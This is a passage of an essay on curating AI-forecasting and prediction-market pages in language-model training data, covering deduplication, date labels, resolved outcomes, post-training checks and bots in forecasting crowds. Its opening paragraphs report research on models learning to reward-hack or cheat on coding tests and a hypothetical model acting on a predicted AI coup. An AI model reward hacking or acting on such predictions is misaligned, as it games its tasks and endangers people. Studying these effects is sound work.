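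A bigger worry is that a model trained on predictions of dangerous AI might come to act as predicted. Meinke and Evans describe a hypothetical model trained on documents from 2023 predicting that advanced AI systems will stage a coup in 2028. Its post-training examples are all harmless and dated 2023 or earlier. If someone uses the model in 2028, it might continue the harmless pattern or act on the prediction. If it acted on the prediction, the predicted date would have affected when its behavior changed. Meinke and Evans found only weak effects of this general kind, in much simpler tasks.

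Text that only describes AI behaviour can sometimes change it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating at the task. The documents contained no demonstrations, but what they said about the models' tendency to cheat changed how much the models cheated.

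Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents described almost exactly the choices in the test, including why the AI made them. A forecasting page is less directly about behavior. For example, "There is a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI" does not describe how an AI behaves when it could deceive its developers. Tice and colleagues also tried adding 881 million tokens of fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this worked much less well. If stories about good AI have little effect on a model's choices, a page of probabilities will probably have even less.

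Even the effect of the synthetic documents faded in a larger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens from the same collection, then trained it to reason through maths, coding and similar problems. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved about as well as the one trained on text about aligned AI, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. All three did about equally well across tests of agents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about the subject at all may have mattered more than whether the AI in the text behaved well.

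Later training can also change what a model does without much changing what it says. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair-trade rules for choosing ships. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter about as often when asked.

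*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar split. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can start to misbehave in other ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being a bad AI. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of cheating and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). A model may therefore pass every test of belief and still not act on the belief as expected.

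Other results show a closer link. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), most models trained to believe they were worthless were 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. But their conformity didn't change, and several other measures depended only on whether the belief was negative, regardless of its subject.

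*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a model's inferred beliefs generally predict its outputs better when the model is more capable. A belief that has little effect on a small model's behavior might therefore have more effect on a leading model's.

Forecasting pages seem more likely to change what a model tells people about AI than how it behaves when it could cheat or deceive. To test this, the four-version experiment could add a fifth version that keeps the AGI dates the same but raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 10%. The tester would then compare how the models act in agent tasks that never mention forecasts, without first asking about their beliefs, because asking could prompt them to act consistently with those beliefs.

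## Choosing which forecasting pages to keep, drop or label

Nobody seems to have curated forecasting pages in different ways and measured what models trained on them predict about AI. The arguments for each option rely on experiments with other text or on reasoning alone. A developer can also combine several options.

| Option | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Leave the pages alone | Tests of how ordinary training handles old and new facts |
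| Drop whole sites | A test of a much broader filter on text about AI |
| Drop test, void and near-empty questions | Reasoning only |
| Remove duplicates | Tests on whole corpora, not on forecasting pages |
| Keep resolved questions with their outcomes | Reasoning, plus tests of later training on outcomes |
| Attach a date to every price | Tests on news and on invented biographies |
| Add later text about what happened | Tests on general web text |
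| Hold pages out for testing | Tests of models trained only on text up to a given date |

### Leaving the pages alone or dropping whole sites

The best reason to keep forecasting pages is that they show habits of thought that most web text lacks. A news article might say that AI could soon win a maths contest, while Manifold's Olympiad market attached a probability, a deadline and, eventually, detailed conditions to that claim. The pages also show people revising their forecasts, sometimes by decades. A model trained on such pages might learn to give probabilities, ask for definitions and revise its views. This is plausible, but it seems that nobody has tested it.

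The price is usually the part of the page that goes out of date fastest, and ordinary training doesn't favour the newest price. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on shuffled web pages crawled from 2020 to 2024. They then asked it about facts that change, such as who coaches a team. Its accuracy peaked for facts from 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024. They suggest that old facts keep reappearing in new crawls. By the same logic, a model trained on every copy of a Metaculus page may tend to give a forecast date that stood for years rather than one that replaced it last month.

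Leaving the pages alone also keeps joke questions and broken text in the training data, and it makes comparisons between models and crowds circular. Dropping every page from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi would solve much of this while removing little text.

But dropping the forecasting sites would leave the pages that quote them. The Decoder's 2023 headline about "human-like AI by 2026" would stay in the corpus, and so would Longterm Wiki's table, which gives a figure for a year before the question existed. The corpus would lose the pages that correct them, and could end up with fewer crowd forecasts that are, on average, more out of date and further from their definitions. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text about well-behaved AI also changed models' choices more than removing text about AI did. Dropping whole sites therefore looks like a poor choice for a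 developer whose main worry is stale AGI dates.

### Removing empty pages and duplicates

Dropping test questions and untraded markets loses little, since the default 50% on an untraded Manifold page isn't anyone's forecast. The only real risk is setting a threshold that also removes informative pages. For example, dropping every question with fewer than 30 traders would remove Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI, which had 23 traders and a full set of rules. It is safer to drop a page only if it has both few forecasters and little text.

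Void questions need more care because the explanation of why a question failed can be more useful than its forecast, as with Metaculus' example about fusion "ignition". A developer can keep the question's rules and discussion and blank out its last price.

Duplicates are a larger problem. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used recent crawls in which only 30–40% of web addresses were new and the rest were repeat visits. The crawls came from FineWeb, a public corpus whose developers remove near-copies within each crawl but not between crawls. When the developers tried removing them between crawls too, models trained on the result did worse. The remaining text had more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and get crawled again.

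That finding is a reason not to deduplicate the whole web aggressively. It doesn't show that a model benefits from forty copies of one AGI forecast, so removing duplicates only from forecasting sites still seems reasonable.

Standard deduplication tools may handle forecasting pages badly. The software that Fabre and colleagues used discards a paragraph if less than 20% of its content is new. If a developer ran it across many copies of a forecasting page, it could remove the unchanged rules from the later copies but keep the changed price. The newest forecasts would then enter the corpus without the rules that define what they predict.

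A better method is to group copies by question and keep or drop each copy whole. For example, the four copies of Metaculus' question on general AI gave forecasts of April 2030, September 2032, August 2032 and April 2030 again. The two middle copies are five days apart and nearly identical, so one can be dropped. The last copy should stay even though its forecast matches the first, because it shows that the crowd returned to its earlier forecast.

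### Keeping resolved questions with their outcomes

Resolved questions could teach a model how often forecasts come true. Suppose many pages give a 70% forecast and end with the word "yes" or "no". During pretraining, the model assigns some probability *q* to "yes" at that point, and the loss that training reduces is −ln *q* if the word is "yes" and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is "no". If 70% of these pages end in "yes", the average loss is

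−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

and it is lowest when *q* is 0.7. If only 60% end in "yes", the best *q* is 0.6, so the model would learn that these forecasts run too high. Ordinary pretraining therefore gives the model a reason to learn how well calibrated the crowd is, provided that the outcome comes after the forecast on the page. If the outcome comes first, the model only learns to guess the price with hindsight.

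This argument rests on the mathematics of the loss, and no one seems to have tested it on forecasting pages. In practice the lesson will be weaker. A copy saved the day before a question resolves mostly shows a price near 0% or 100%, so there is little to learn from it. Copies saved months earlier would be better.

A worse problem is that resolved questions can be badly unrepresentative. For example, a site might have 100 questions about whether different AI milestones will happen before 2036. If ten of the milestones happen by the end of 2026, those ten questions will resolve yes, but the other 90 can't resolve no until 2036. If a developer keeps only the questions resolved by the end of 2026, every answer in the corpus will be yes, and a model could learn that bold predictions about AI always come true.

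Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in sets of questions used to test models. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away. Their fix also works for training data. The developer should attach outcomes only to questions whose deadlines have passed, and leave the rest marked as open. The developer should also check a random sample of outcomes against the news, because Polymarket has settled several markets in ways that were mistaken or disputed.

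### Attaching dates and sources

Putting a date on every forecast is the option with the best evidence. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a small model on news from 2010 to 2018. For one version, they began each passage with its year, such as "year: 2014". They then tested both versions on filling in facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for, and scored the answers out of 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones.

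| Version | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Without years | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| With years | 29.6 | 22.2 |

These gains are modest, and they shrank when the news covered 2004 to 2018, but the experiment addresses the right problem. Without dates, the model tended to average over conflicting statements, often giving the name that was most prominent over the whole period. Undated AGI forecasts of 2057, 2031 and 2033 in training data conflict in the same way.

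Dates help only if training leads the model to use them. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on dated records about invented people who change jobs and cities. Models trained on the records in random order learned to use the year and could say where someone worked in 2005 or in 2020, while those trained on the same records in date order mostly learned the latest facts.

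Suppose half the copies of a page forecast AGI in 2057 and half in 2031. Without a date, a model can do no better than give each year a 50% chance, for a loss of one bit per prediction. With a date, it can predict the year correctly for every copy, so the date reduces the loss by one bit. If all the copies in one stretch of training come from the same month, they give the same year, and the date doesn't reduce the loss at all. Zhao and Zhu measured a reduction close to zero when the records came in date order.

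Training in date order is an alternative to labelling. Fabre and colleagues found that a model trained this way was much more accurate on recent facts than one trained on shuffled text, although the two models' crawls covered slightly different years. It also lost more older knowledge. Mixing pages from 2020 into the last stage of training restored some of that knowledge at the expense of some newer knowledge. For AGI forecasts, date order would favour learning the crowd's latest number, while labels in shuffled text would favour learning how the number had changed. Labels seem the better choice, because a model that has learned that the crowd's forecast moved by decades has good reason not to adopt the latest one.

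A label can also name the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's site name above its text for the first 90% of training. They used plain text for the rest so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on general tests as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

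A model trained with "metaculus.com" above every Metaculus page might therefore keep the crowd's dates more separate from its general view of AI, but follow them more closely whenever a user mentions Metaculus. No one seems to have tested this on forecasts. Meaningless codes also worked in place of site names, which suggests that source labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

A specific label such as "Metaculus, saved 12 July 2025" is probably more useful than "forecasting site". *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training while labels for topic and quality did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality labels could help if they were fine-grained, but that combining them with web addresses brought no further benefit by the end of training. Both papers measured general ability, so they are weak evidence about labels that give dates.

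For a page whose price changes daily, the date the crawler saved it is a much better label than the date shown on the page. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that wrong publication dates can let later facts into a corpus that should end earlier. Paleka and colleagues found a search result dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

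Adding today's date to the prompt is unlikely to replace filtering and labeling pages. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's administrative reform, reports that earlier work found mostly small gains from adding the date. Even with the date, a model can't tell which of several remembered forecasts is the newest if it never learned when each was made.

### Adding text about what happened later

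A developer can keep a stale forecast and add newer text that supersedes it. For the 44% forecast of Olympiad gold, that text would be news stories about the models that won gold in July 2025. AGI forecasts have no outcome to report, so the developer can add newer forecasts and test results.

Öncel and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by training six open models on web pages newer than the models' training cutoffs. Five of the six got better at answering questions about later news, and average scores on thirteen general tests barely changed. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a less strictly filtered set of 40 billion.

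The averages don't show how many individual answers got better or worse. On true-or-false questions about later events, one model changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are due to guessing, but a developer who adds later text to fix one forecast should check that others haven't become worse.

New text may also have to outweigh a lot of old text. In Zhao and Zhu's experiments, models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a correction than models trained in random order. Year labels may help, since Dhingra and colleagues updated their labelled model in a thirtieth of the steps that retraining took, without losing older facts.

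Developers who have to choose between older and newer text have some reason to prefer the newer. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models trained on older web text and tested on newer text lose more performance than models trained on newer text and tested on older text. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by a model's choice of verbs shifted with the data in each stage of pretraining. A few updated Metaculus pages won't change a model's sense of the present, but a large amount of recent text might.

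If a developer adds text it has written or chosen to support a particular AGI date, the model's forecast becomes partly the developer's own. Dropping pages doesn't carry this risk. If text is added, news about past events is safer than new predictions.

### Holding pages out for testing

A developer who wants to test a model's forecasting ability can keep some questions out of the training corpus. The developer has to remove every copy of those questions, including reposts and quotations in news articles. Many quotations can't be matched to a question, so some copies will always remain.

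A more thorough approach is to train only on text from before a certain date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) did this with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, producing a model for each month from 2013 to 2024. These models performed nearly as well as ordinary ones of similar size, though they trailed on several tests. *TiMoE* (2025) instead trains a separate part of the model on each period and switches off the parts that come after the date of the question. Either method would let a researcher test what a model expected of AI before a given forecast appeared, but no developer would restrict a commercial assistant this way just to keep forecasting tests uncontaminated.

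Most developers don't need to drop forecasting pages to keep forecasting tests fair. Questions that open after a model's release can't be in its training data, and Paleka and colleagues propose scoring models on how far they beat the crowd, which removes the reward for copying its forecasts. Holding pages out is more useful for measuring their influence on the model. A developer can remove a random 10% of questions from the corpus, then compare the model's forecasts on those questions with its forecasts on the rest. If the forecasts on the removed questions are further from the market price at the cutoff, the pages had an effect. This test adds almost no work, because it uses the model that the developer was going to train anyway.

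### A rule set and six sample pages

The rules below combine the options whose benefits seem to outweigh their drawbacks. The thresholds are judgment calls, and a developer should adjust them after trying them on a few hundred pages.

1. Choose a random 10% of questions and remove every page about them.
2. Drop a page if the site marks it as a test, or if it has fewer than five forecasters and no rules or discussion.
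3. Group the remaining copies by question. Drop a copy if its rules are unchanged and its forecast is within five percentage points, or six months, of the previous copy's.
4. Above each page, put the site, the question's full title and the day the crawler saved it. For a news story, use the day of publication.
5. If the forecast itself could be more than three months older than that date, blank out the number and keep the rest.
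6. If the deadline has passed, add the outcome and its date at the end. If the question is void, say so and blank out its last forecast.
7. If a page gives an AGI date without a definition, add one sentence to the label with the question's main requirements.
8. Never drop or change a forecast because it seems too high, too low or too alarming.

These are the results for six pages, assuming none of them falls in the random 10%. The test question is invented, and the others appeared in earlier sections.

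| Page | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's market on Olympiad gold, saved on 12 July 2025 at 45% | Keep, with the date above and the yes outcome below | Busy market with detailed rules and a known result |
| Unofficial copy of Manifold's AGI question, giving 2036.04 | Keep the rules, blank out the number | The copy's price may be much older than the day a crawler saved it |
| Manifold question titled "test", at 50% with no traders or rules | Drop | The number is only the default price |
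| The Decoder's 2023 story on "human-like AI by 2026" | Keep, with the date and a sentence on the test's requirements | The headline gives the date for the weaker of two questions |
| April 2025 copy of the Olympiad market, headed "Resolved N/A" | Keep the discussion, blank out the price, correct the status by hand | The play-money version was still open |
| Metaculus' question on extinction within five years of AGI, at 1% | Keep, with the day it was saved | The forecast is unresolved and hard to trust, but neither is a reason to remove it |

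The page headed "Resolved N/A" is the hardest for software to label. A program would mark the question as void, which would add a false statement to the corpus, because the market later resolved yes. A person has to read pages like this. That is practical for questions about AGI and AI risk, which probably number in the hundreds or low thousands, but not for every sports market.

Rule 8 keeps developers from removing pages because they dislike the forecasts. A developer may dislike a page that gives a high chance of catastrophe, or one that suggests its own product will be slow to arrive. If it removed such pages, its model's forecasts would reflect the company's preferences, and users would have no way to tell.

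The model shouldn't learn to recite the labels. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by leaving site names out of the loss, so their model could use the names but wasn't trained to produce them. The same would work for dates and definitions. Outcomes should stay in the loss, because a model learns calibration only by training to predict them.

### Checks after training

None of these checks is very informative without a comparison. The comparison that takes the least compute is to train a small model twice, once on the corpus with the new rules applied and once without them, before applying the rules to a large model's training data.

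The tester should first repeat the AGI elicitation with search turned off. Good signs are that the model's forecast changes less when the prompt names Metaculus, and that it no longer gives an old crowd date as if it were current. A later or earlier date is not in itself a success, since nobody knows the right one. The tester should also ask what AGI date Metaculus was forecasting in 2022 and in early 2025. A model that has learned from the labels should answer roughly mid-2057 and 2030. If it gives the same year for both, the date labels haven't worked.

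The developer can then run the test that attributes one number to four sources. Keeping resolved questions could teach a model that prices are usually reliable, which might lead it to give more weight to any market, even one with three traders. If this happens in the test, the developer can add the number of forecasters to each label and test again.

The next step is to test the model on questions that opened after its training data ended. The difference between two versions of the model is likely to be small. If the difference in their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02 requires about 440 questions. Using questions that resolve soon will produce a result within weeks, but it won't show whether the model's forecast of when AGI will arrive has improved.

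Finally, the tester should look for lost knowledge of AI. General tests could miss this, because few of their questions are about AI. The tester could check more directly by asking the model what a Turing test is, how two definitions of AGI differ, what AI achieved at the 2025 Olympiad, and why a market on human extinction can't reward its winners. If the curated model does worse on these questions, the rules are removing too much. For comparison, Tice and colleagues' method of adding text lowered the average score across seven general tests by at most 4 percentage points.

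### How live search brings the forecasts back

Many assistants look things up while answering, so a crowd forecast can reach a user even if the developer removed every copy from the training data. For example, an assistant asked when AGI will arrive might find a Metaculus page with that morning's forecast. The weight it gives the forecast then depends on how it treats advice, and curating the training data may have little effect on the answer.

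Search solves the problem of stale prices when it returns the live page, but it can also return a news story from 2023 or an undated, unofficial copy.

This is another reason to keep the rules and discussions in the training data. The search snippet may contain only a title and a date, which is all a model has to go on if it never came across the question in training. A model trained on the rules and discussions may know that Metaculus' question on general AI requires the AI to assemble a model car, and can warn the user that the date is for an unusual definition of general AI.

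Developers can also curate the forecasts a model retrieves through search. The search tool could give the model each forecast with the day it was retrieved, the number of forecasters and the main requirements, and leave out forecasts it can't date. Developers can change these settings in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a training corpus.

### When the crowd includes AI

Language models are also starting to contribute to crowd forecasts. Companies and hobbyists now enter AI forecasters, or bots, in Metaculus tournaments, and some bots trade on prediction markets. A page saved in 2026 may therefore contain model forecasts, which later models will train on.

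The bots now forecast well enough to matter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Metaculus Pros, who are among the site's top human forecasters. A negative score means the Pros won, and zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
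| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove equality. Individual Pros still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the typical bot is much weaker than the best ones.

The Pros are a harder standard than the ordinary crowd, and by May 2026 the best models were already close to the accuracy of Metaculus' community forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first. He works with a company that makes a forecasting bot, but a year earlier he had argued that models couldn't compete with the best people. All of these contests use questions that resolve within months, so they don't show that bots are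 good at predicting AGI.

Some bots may be moving real-money prices too. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder at a forecasting conference who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Winners are more likely than losers to attend such a conference and tell these stories. But if even a few of the stories are true, prices on some markets already reflect models' forecasts.

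Bots that follow the crowd can make it slower to change. Suppose that bots have half the weight in a crowd forecast for AGI, and that each bot's date is 80% the crowd's last date and 20% its own view. News then leads every human forecaster to move their date ten years earlier, while the bots' own views stay the same. The crowd's date moves by only five years at first. Once the bots take in the new date, the total becomes 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 7 years, then 7.8, and it never gets past about 8.3. If the bots find the crowd's date through search, each round may take a day. If they rely on what they learned in training, it takes until the next model. (Metaculus' median would move differently.)

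The number of forecasters on a page also becomes less informative, because a thousand forecasters might include several hundred bots that are built on the same few models and tend to make the same mistakes. A model trained to trust large crowds would then be trusting forecasts from models similar to itself.

Developers can't filter out bot forecasts, because a page rarely shows which forecasts came from bots. The date label helps a little, since the forecasts in copies from before 2024 probably came almost entirely from people. For later copies, a developer could ask the sites for a crowd forecast that leaves out known bot accounts, and put that number in the label beside the public one. That number would still include forecasts from people who ask a chatbot and enter its answer as their own.
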